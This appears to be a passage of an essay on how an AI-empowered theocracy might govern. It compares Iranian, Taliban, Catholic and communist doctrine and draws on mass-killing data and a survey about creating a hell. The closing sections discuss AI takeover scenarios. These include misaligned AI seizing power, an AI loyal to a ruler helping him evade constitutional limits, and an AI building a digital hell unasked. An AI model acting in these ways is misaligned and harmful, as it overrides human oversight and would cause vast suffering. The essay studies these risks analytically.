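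Iran's constitution promises extensive welfare. Article 29 makes social security and medical care a universal right, and the next two articles promise free schooling and suitable housing. Article 43 provides for interest-free loans to people who lack the means to work, and Article 49 requires the government to confiscate wealth gained through usury, bribery or embezzlement and return it to its owners. Millions of Iranians are still poor, but a government with an advanced AI economy could keep these promises cheaply. Its subjects might then be comfortable and well educated while it still punished them for what they believed or wore.

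The law of retribution also allows mercy, because a murder victim's family may forgive the killer, often in return for money. In 2025 at least 566 Iranians sentenced to death for murder escaped execution this way, compared with the 747 whom the state hanged. Forgiveness is therefore more common than in many legal systems that have the death penalty. But the rule also favours killers with money and gives families power over a crime that, in many countries, only the state may prosecute or pardon.

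Religious law can restrain a ruler too, as the traditional rules on property and contracts did. Article 38 of Iran's constitution forbids torture, and Article 142 requires the head of the judiciary to check whether the Leader and his family have grown rich in office. But the Leader appoints the head of the judiciary, and Iran Human Rights reports that interrogators widely use torture to extract confessions. These limits would restrain the ruler more if the officials enforcing them did not depend on him. An AI loyal to the code could in principle enforce Article 38 even against the Leader, but one loyal to the Leader would help him evade it.

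### Technologies that scripture never mentions

Nobody knows what a theocracy would decide about digital minds, because no religious court has had to rule on them. We can only extrapolate from religious authorities' decisions about other technologies, which vary more than the rules on alcohol or adultery in the table.

Artificial reproduction has the longest record of religious rulings. The Catholic Church has rejected in vitro fertilisation since 1987, even for a married couple using their own eggs and sperm, because it separates conception from sex and often destroys embryos. Two Sunni authorities, Al-Azhar in 1980 and the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in 1986, allowed the procedure for married couples but prohibited donors because they believed donation would confuse a child's lineage. Iran's clerics are more permissive on this subject than the Vatican or most Sunni jurists. Ali Khamenei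 permitted donated eggs and sperm under certain conditions in 1999, and a 2003 law allowed infertile couples to receive donated embryos.

Religious authorities have been more cautious about human enhancement. Muslim jurists often cite a verse in which Satan vows to make people alter God's creation (4:119). In 1998 the Muslim World League's council of jurists accepted genetic engineering to prevent or treat disease but rejected its use to improve the human race. In 2007 the Fiqh Academy similarly allowed surgery to repair injuries and deformities, but not to reshape a healthy person just to follow fashion. The Vatican also accepts some gene therapy and opposes genetic enhancement.

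Advanced technology would make the line between treatment and enhancement hard to maintain. If most people lived to 150, jurists might come to regard ageing as a disease, and would then count a drug against it as medicine rather than enhancement. Khomeini's approval of sex reassignment shows that a jurist may accept a very large change to the body if he regards it as treatment.

The clearest recent statement about AI personhood comes from Pope Leo XIV, who told scientists at the Vatican on 30 October 2026 that machines are "tools, not persons". According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, he warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity". The Italian text of the speech, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia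 Accademia per la Vita* (2026), also quotes his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he wrote that AI systems have no experience, no body, and no joy or pain.

These arguments are separate. If scientists found good evidence that an AI could suffer, the claim that it has no experience would fail, but the argument about responsibility would remain, since a company could use an AI with legal personhood to avoid responsibility whether or not the AI felt anything. A Catholic government could also use the pope's remark about bodies to deny that an uploaded human mind was a person. The pope was not discussing uploads, so this would be an extrapolation, but it would fit the Church's teaching that a human being is a union of body and soul.

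Leo XIV also said that decisions about life, liberty and the use of force must always remain under effective human control. A Catholic theocracy that obeyed him could not hand control of its courts, police and army to AI, so it would still rely on people who might disobey or change their minds. A later pope could interpret the rule more loosely, as popes have done with other teachings.

Muslim governments have not settled the question of AI personhood. At an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2017, Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot. This was a publicity stunt with no known legal effect, but it suggests that the kingdom's rulers did not consider the idea obviously insulting to religion. Islamic law could also allow a limited form of AI personhood. Jurists have long allowed religious endowments to own property and owe debts, and modern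 Muslim states recognise companies as legal persons. These states could give an AI similar powers without deciding whether it had a soul.

A digital mind might need much more than the right to own property. In several hadith, God orders the makers of pictures to bring their creations to life on Judgment Day, and they cannot. A Taliban judge who already bans photographs of living things could reason that simulating a person is a worse form of the same sin. An Iranian jurist might see simulating a person as a way to extend life, and look for conditions under which he could permit it. If nobody ruled on the matter, the law might treat digital minds as ordinary software, which an owner may copy, edit or delete. This would not require the classical law of slavery, which concerns human beings.

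People might also use technology to avoid old rules without breaking them. A woman could wear the required veil and project an image of her face in front of it, or a drinker could switch to a drug that no jurist had considered. Jurists can close such gaps by analogy, as they did when they extended the Quran's prohibition of wine to other intoxicants, and an AI could search for new gaps before anyone used them. The rulers would have to decide whether to close every gap, because some, like the Saudi banks' "commission", are useful to the state.

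### How worldwide power might change the rules

A regime that ruled everywhere might become harsher because nobody outside could restrain it. Iran's government gave its 1998 assurance about Rushdie to improve relations with Britain, and Saudi Arabia's reforms are partly meant to attract foreign visitors and investors. Rushdie survived for decades because another state protected him. Arguments from treaties, such as Taqi Usmani's case against practising slavery, would also fail if there were no other states to make treaties with.

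The regime's promises of restraint might also expire. Many classical jurists regarded peace with non-Muslim states as a truce, and Shafi'i jurists limited it to ten years when Muslims were weak. Modern Muslim states accept permanent treaties and borders, and the Taliban have shown no sign of planning to conquer the world. But a group that cannot conquer its neighbours loses little by promising to leave them alone, so the promise is weak evidence of what it would do with overwhelming power.

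On the other hand, governing a diverse population has often made rulers more tolerant. The Mughal emperor Akbar, a Muslim who governed a largely Hindu India, abolished the jizya, a tax on non-Muslims, in 1564. A worldwide Islamic theocracy would also have to let the world's two billion Muslims follow different schools of Islamic law, as Article 12 of Iran's constitution does, or force most of them to follow a school other than their own. And without foreign enemies, it would have less reason to treat a woman's uncovered hair as a sign of loyalty to the West.

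Iran Human Rights found that executions in Iran tend to rise when the authorities fear unrest, and also when other countries are paying attention elsewhere. In a worldwide theocracy, if AI surveillance made rebellion impossible, the rulers would have less to fear and might kill fewer people. But no foreign governments would be left to object if they killed more.

Akbar's tolerance did not last. His great-grandson Aurangzeb restored the jizya, a tax on non-Muslims, in 1679. Both emperors needed Hindu officers and taxpayers, which limited how harshly even Aurangzeb could treat Hindus. A ruler with an automated economy and AI soldiers would need neither, so his tolerance of unbelievers would depend much more on what he believed God required.

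## Comparison with secular dictatorships and misaligned AI

A secular dictator with AI soldiers and an automated economy would not need his subjects either, so his treatment of them would also depend on his beliefs. Communist governments offer the best test of whether religion makes such beliefs harder to change, because they have founders, official doctrines and revered texts but claim no divine authority for them.

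### China's verdict on Mao

Mao Zedong died in September 1976. The following February, China's main official newspapers published an editorial promising to uphold whatever policies Mao had decided and follow whatever instructions he had given. This formula, the "two whatevers", protected his chosen successor, Hua Guofeng. It also treated Mao's words as a closed scripture that nobody living could correct.

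Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had removed from office in April 1976, had reason to object. In May 1977 he argued that the two whatevers did not accord with Marxism, partly because Mao had admitted that some of his statements were wrong. Deng's supporters used an old phrase that Mao had made famous, "seek truth from facts", to argue against Mao's policies. By the end of 1978 Deng was the most powerful man in the party.

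The party then spent more than a year drafting an official judgement of Mao. In *Remarks On Successive Drafts of the “Resolution On Certain Questions”*, Deng (1981) told the drafters to criticise Mao's mistakes but keep Mao Zedong Thought, the official name for Mao's doctrine. He warned that discrediting Mao would discredit the party and the state.

The Communist Party of China's *Resolution on Certain Questions in the History of Our Party* (1981) followed this advice. It blamed Mao for starting and leading the Cultural Revolution, the decade of purges and mob violence that began in 1966, and called it the worst setback since the party took power in 1949. But it ranked his achievements above his errors. It also defined Mao Zedong Thought as the collective wisdom of the party, so the mistakes of his last years counted as departures from his own doctrine. Muslim reformers similarly say that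 jurists misunderstood sharia, but the party could attribute such errors to the doctrine's founder himself.

The resolution came less than five years after Mao's death. It also settled a struggle for power, since the same meeting replaced Hua as party chairman (Communist Party of China, *Communique of the Sixth Plenary Session of the Eleventh Central Committee*, 1981). By then the government was letting families farm their own plots again, and within a few years it had dismantled Mao's rural communes.

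The party's own right to rule was not open to revision. In 1979 Deng named four principles that nobody was allowed to question, including party leadership and Mao Zedong Thought. That autumn, a court sentenced Wei Jingsheng, an electrician who had called for democracy, to 15 years in prison.

Later leaders continued to reject the Cultural Revolution but weakened a safeguard against another Mao. The 1982 constitution limited presidents to two terms, and in 2018 the legislature removed the limit. In 2021 the party adopted another resolution on its history. According to the South China Morning Post's *Cultural Revolution was a catastrophe and Mao was responsible*, the resolution upheld the rejection of the Cultural Revolution but focused on the merits of the current leader, Xi Jinping, who was preparing for a third term.

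### North Korea's Ten Principles

North Korea's nearest equivalent to scripture is the Ten Principles, which Kim Jong Il issued in 1974 as he was becoming successor to his father, Kim Il Sung, the state's founder. Under them, people must obey Kim Il Sung unconditionally and make his instructions their creed. Daily NK, a Seoul news site with sources inside the country, reports that the principles have 65 sub-clauses and in practice outrank both the constitution and the party's orders. Every citizen memorises them, according to the site's *NK Adds Kim Jong Il to ‘Ten Principles’*.

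The news agency Asiapress found that the Ten Principles went unchanged for 39 years, until Kim Jong Un's government revised them in 2013. The new version honoured his dead father as the equal of his grandfather and required the family's bloodline to lead the revolution forever. In Iran, Khomeini ordered a revision of the constitution after only ten years.

Kim Jong Un has since abandoned one of his grandfather's central goals. Kim Il Sung invaded South Korea in 1950 to unify the country, and his successors kept reunification as a national mission. At a party meeting in late 2023, Kim Jong Un declared that the two Koreas were separate, hostile states. In January 2024 he ordered officials to remove reunification from the constitution, and satellite images soon showed that a large monument to it in the capital was gone.

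North Korea's ruling party removed the goal of unification from its charter in June 2024, according to South Korean intelligence. Outsiders could read the full charter only in September 2026, when a South Korean research institute released it (IANS, *North Korea drops unification goal, cements Kim as sole leader*, 2026). Jung (2026) reported in *North Korea erases goal of unification from party charter* that the new text also cuts references to the earlier Kims' legacy and expands Kim Jong Un's authority.

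North Korea's parliament amended the constitution in March 2026, but the government did not publish the new text until November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). The new text defines South Korea as a foreign neighbour. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) adds that the text highlights Kim's power to veto parliament's decisions and gives less attention to his father and grandfather.

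North Korea's dead leaders still have official status. *Constitution of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (2026)*, as translated by the Pyongyang Examiner (2026), keeps "Kimilsungism-Kimjongilism" as the state's sole guiding principle. But it also requires the state to conduct all its affairs according to the present leader's ideas and intentions, so he decides what the doctrine named after his ancestors requires.

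### Is secular doctrine easier to revise?

China and North Korea both changed important doctrines within a few years, and so did Saudi Arabia when its king let women drive. Each change began with a leader who had authority over the doctrine and something to gain from changing it. The Catholic Church changed much more slowly, partly because popes had to reconcile new teachings with old ones. So the speed of revision seems to depend at least as much on who controls the doctrine as on whether it is religious.

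Religion still makes some changes harder. A communist party can announce that its founder made terrible mistakes, but a Muslim government could hardly say this of Muhammad, and certainly not of God. Reformers have to argue instead that jurists misread a verse, that a hadith is unreliable or that the public interest requires an exception. Secular doctrines also promise results in this world. Chinese officials could see that Mao's communes had left farmers poor, but nobody can check whether obedience brings a reward after death.

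Visible failure does not always discredit a secular doctrine, though. A famine killed hundreds of thousands of North Koreans in the 1990s, but the Kim family stayed in power and kept the Ten Principles. A secular ruler who punishes anyone for mentioning failure can protect his doctrine from evidence almost as well as a cleric who appeals to the afterlife.

### Why revolutionary regimes last

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way offer a non-religious explanation for the durability of such governments. In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), they compared authoritarian regimes established since 1900. Those that began in violent social revolutions lasted nearly three times as long on average as the others, and 71% survived at least 30 years, compared with 19% of the rest.

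They attribute this to the conflict that revolutions provoke. Revolutionaries attack powerful groups at home and frighten neighbouring states, which often leads to civil or foreign war. If the new government survives, its leaders have usually become more united, built a loyal army and police force, and destroyed rival centres of power such as the old army, landowners or an independent clergy. Iran fits this account well. Its war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988 strengthened the Revolutionary Guards, and the government crushed its domestic opponents while the war went on. The Soviet Union, China, Vietnam and Cuba followed a similar path without religion.

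Provoking enemies can also destroy a regime early. Levitsky and Way's examples are the Hungarian communist government of 1919, the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia and the first Taliban emirate, all of which fell to foreign armies. Their data include only two religious regimes, one long-lived and one short-lived, which is too few to tell whether faith adds anything to the effect of revolution on a regime's survival.

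A regime can also last without keeping its original values. China's communists have governed since 1949, but the country now has private companies and billionaires. Iran's revolutionaries have kept theocratic rule and compulsory hijab in law, but they have reversed their policy on birth control twice. A revolution creates an organisation that can hold on to power, and the organisation's leaders may find it useful to change their beliefs.

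### Deaths from mass violence

Secular governments have committed most of the largest mass killings of the past two centuries. In their essay on fanaticism, Althaus and his co-authors collected 116 mass killings since 1800 that each caused more than 100,000 deaths and together caused 266 million. They classified those with more than 500,000 deaths, which account for 253 million of the total, by type of government and by motive. They define a totalitarian regime as an authoritarian one that also controls beliefs and almost all of private life.

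| Who did the killing | Deaths, millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 | 30% |
| Democracies | under 8 | under 3% |
| Fanatics under any kind of rule | 174 | 69% |
| Actors without fanatical motives | 40 | 16% |

The last two rows divide the same deaths by motive and leave about 39 million in neither group. Most of the fanatical killing, 138 million deaths, took place under totalitarian regimes. Althaus and his co-authors use "fanaticism" to cover communist and fascist ideologies as well as religious ones.

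The essay's totals cover only intentional killing, so they leave out the roughly 30 million deaths in the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, and 25 to 30 million in famines in British India. The essay does include the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, on the grounds that Stalin deliberately made it worse. But for three nineteenth-century episodes with poor records, it also counts deaths from disease and hunger. The count starts in 1800, so it excludes most of the Atlantic and Islamic slave trades.

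Judging motives is harder still. The essay names fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities, all except King Leopold's rule in the Congo and the First World War. One of the eight is the Dungan Revolt of 1862–77 in north-western China, which grew out of violence between Muslim and Han Chinese neighbours. Both sides massacred civilians, and Qing troops killed many more people while restoring imperial rule, so "fanaticism" describes only part of what happened. Althaus and his co-authors acknowledge that they are not historians and that many of their classifications are uncertain, but they are more confident that fanaticism contributed to most of the deaths.

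One reader of the essay objected that unequal power explains atrocities better than belief does, since the Mongols and European colonists killed enormous numbers of people mainly because they could. Althaus and his co-authors replied that the United States was even more dominant after 1990 and that relatively few great atrocities occurred in that period. They think the values of whoever has the power matter most. Both sides have a point, because fanatics kill few people if they lack military power, and armies also kill for reasons other than belief, such as taking land.

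The largest religious case is the Taiping Rebellion, in which more than 20 million people died. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, believed he was Jesus's younger brother, and from 1853 he ruled part of China from Nanjing as a theocracy. He banned opium and, for a time, separated husbands from wives. He also rewrote passages of the Bible that he found immoral, though theocrats rarely change their scripture.

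These numbers don't show that theocracy is safer than communism. At their height, communist governments ruled more than a third of humanity and had railways, modern weapons and large police forces, while modern theocracies have governed only a few per cent of the world's population. Althaus and his co-authors count three states today as clearly under fanatical rule (Iran, Afghanistan and North Korea), which together have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. No modern case shows whether a religious government with Stalin's power would kill as many people as he did or far fewer.

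### Values that leave little room

Deaths are also a poor measure of the harm a permanent government would do, since it might kill few people and still prevent many good lives. Althaus and his co-authors argue that fanatics have "fussy" preferences, which only a small fraction of possible worlds could satisfy. Someone who wants nobody to suffer torture can accept an enormous variety of societies, but someone who also wants everyone to hold one faith, dress in one way and avoid most music and books can accept very few. Such a person might regard a world full of happy digital minds as an abomination and forbid it.

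Fussy values also make compromise difficult. If one group wants people to be happy and another wants them to be wise, they can build a society of happy, wise people and both get most of what they want. But Nazis wanted a world without Jews, so no shared society could satisfy both Nazis and Jews. A fanatic may also regard bargaining over a sacred value as a betrayal. A selfish dictator might settle for wealth and safety and leave distant galaxies to others, but a fanatic who believes that sin anywhere offends God is unlikely to be content with his own territory.

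This argument applies to fanatics of every kind, and actual theocracies are less rigid than it implies. Iran's leaders secretly bought American weapons in the 1980s, some through Israel, while denouncing both countries. Many Muslim jurists also presume that an act is permitted unless a text forbids it. A theocracy that followed this principle would allow most new inventions and ways of living, although the Taliban's emir has given himself the power to forbid even permitted things.

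Much would therefore depend on whether the ruler treated silence in scripture as permission. A secular doctrine can be as intrusive as any religious rule about hair or beards. North Korea's Ten Principles, for example, regulate how people handle portraits of the leader.

### Who would create a hell?

Some people who believe the wicked deserve endless pain might want to inflict it themselves if technology allowed it. Althaus and his co-authors therefore surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They analysed only the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, gave a plausible age and did not badly contradict themselves about what share of humanity deserves happiness or pain.

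Respondents said whether they supported creating a hell, wanted a system of extreme punishment or would create one themselves. To count as consistent, they also had to say in separate questions that the punishment should last forever and that at least 1% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. By this test, 11% to 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan favoured creating a hell, compared with 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The countries split similarly on the other two proposals.

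Religion does not explain this pattern. Most respondents in both China and Britain were atheists or agnostics, but the two countries fall into different groups. Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, where nearly everyone is Muslim, also fall into different groups. Support for creating a hell correlated only moderately with sadism and with agreement that some sources of knowledge are always right and nobody should doubt them.

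The samples are too weak to rank the countries. All three countries with high figures came from one recruitment service, while the main British and American samples came from another. Only 13% of the Pakistani respondents met the conditions for inclusion. Before the consistency checks, 51% of the Pakistani sample supported a hell, but only about 10% also wanted the punishment to last forever and to apply to at least 1% of humanity. Many people were probably expressing disgust at evil, or thinking of hell as a deterrent, without meaning that anyone should build one. Even so, Althaus and his co-authors find the results worrying, because a person with a powerful enough AI might only have to state a wish for it to be carried out.

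Orthodox theology is an obstacle to any plan to build a hell. Christians and Muslims traditionally teach that God created hell and that final judgement belongs to him, so a human who built one would be usurping God's role. Althaus and his co-authors know of no serious theologian who has proposed doing so. Many Christians also believe that God will eventually save everyone or that the damned cease to exist, and Sufi Muslims emphasise God's mercy.

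A determined fanatic can get around such teaching. In one hadith, Muhammad forbids punishing anyone with fire, because only God may do so. The Islamic State still burned a captured Jordanian pilot to death in a cage and published the film in February 2015, arguing that this was fair retaliation for air strikes. A ruler might also persuade himself that he was carrying out God's sentence, or that he had a duty to make scripture come true. Secular governments have built places of torment without any theology, as the Khmer Rouge did with its prison at Tuol Sleng.

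### A permanent theocracy or a misaligned AI

Suppose a theocracy ruled the world forever, but its AI otherwise kept people healthy and prosperous. Most people alive today would surely prefer this to a misaligned AI that killed everyone. People under harsh religious law still fall in love, bring up children, make jokes and enjoy food, and many share their rulers' faith. Women, religious minorities and gay people would suffer much more than others, but most of them would probably still choose to live.

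Unlike extinction, a theocracy also leaves some chance of recovery, because its rulers or their AI might one day revise the code.

Deliberate cruelty could reverse this judgement. An AI that wants the Earth's atoms for some other purpose would kill people but have no reason to keep them in pain, whereas a ruler who thinks his enemies deserve to suffer might keep them alive to punish them. Suppose 10 billion people are alive, a new generation replaces them every 25 years, and the ruler sends 1% of each generation to a digital hell that nobody ever leaves. Each generation adds 100 million victims. After 2,500 years the hell would hold as many people as the living world, and after a million years it would hold 400 times as many. Even a very happy living population might not outweigh that much suffering. No theocracy has announced such an aim, so the scenario is much less likely than ordinary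 repression, but it is hard to ignore because so many people would suffer.

The researcher Tom Davidson makes a broader argument against human rulers in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He points out that people fall far short of their own moral standards and the world often rewards them for behaving badly. Language models when he wrote were already kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. He therefore expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person, though he accepts that training them to complete long tasks for profit could make them less nice.

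One reader of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* commented that he and others had considered the question before and concluded that rule by a human would probably be better on average. He also noted that people were misreading the title, in which a human takeover only "might" be worse.

The same discussion included a reason to doubt the optimistic view of AI. AI values may be better than human values on average but also much more uncertain, and an AI that seizes power has probably turned out worse than expected. In an example with invented numbers, humans average 0 on a scale of goodness, with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems average 1, with a standard deviation of 3. If scores are normally distributed and only humans and AI systems below −1 try to take over, the AI systems that try average about −2.8, compared with about −1.5 for the humans, even though AI systems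 score higher overall.

The comparison changes again if the human is a theocratic ruler rather than a person chosen at random. His laws and past conduct make his rule easier to predict than an unknown AI's. Judging by them, his rule would be bad for many people, but humanity would usually survive. But a man who had conquered the world would probably be more ruthless than most clerics.

The AI's goals matter just as much. Some misaligned systems might take power from humans but let them live comfortably, which could easily be better than living under the Taliban. Others might fill space with AI minds. Althaus and his co-authors imagine one future with trillions of AI beings who have the character of the Buddha, and another with trillions who have the character of Stalin. Humans would have lost control in both, but the first might be wonderful for those living in it.

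People with different ethical views could therefore agree on all these facts and rank the outcomes differently. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive will consider a massacre far worse than a harsh government. If future lives count equally, a theocracy that forbids digital minds and space settlement might be nearly as bad as extinction, because almost all the people who could have existed never will. Those who give priority to preventing suffering may prefer an empty world to one with a permanent hell in it. A believer might think that strict law saves souls if the rulers have the right religion, and that this would outweigh any earthly harm.

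The two dangers could also combine. A religious government that tried to build a loyal AI might produce one that had learned scripture's descriptions of damnation but not the limits theologians place on them. Such an AI might create a hell to fulfill the scripture, or to please rulers who expected one to exist, even if they had never asked for it. An AI with no interest in human beings would have no reason to do that.
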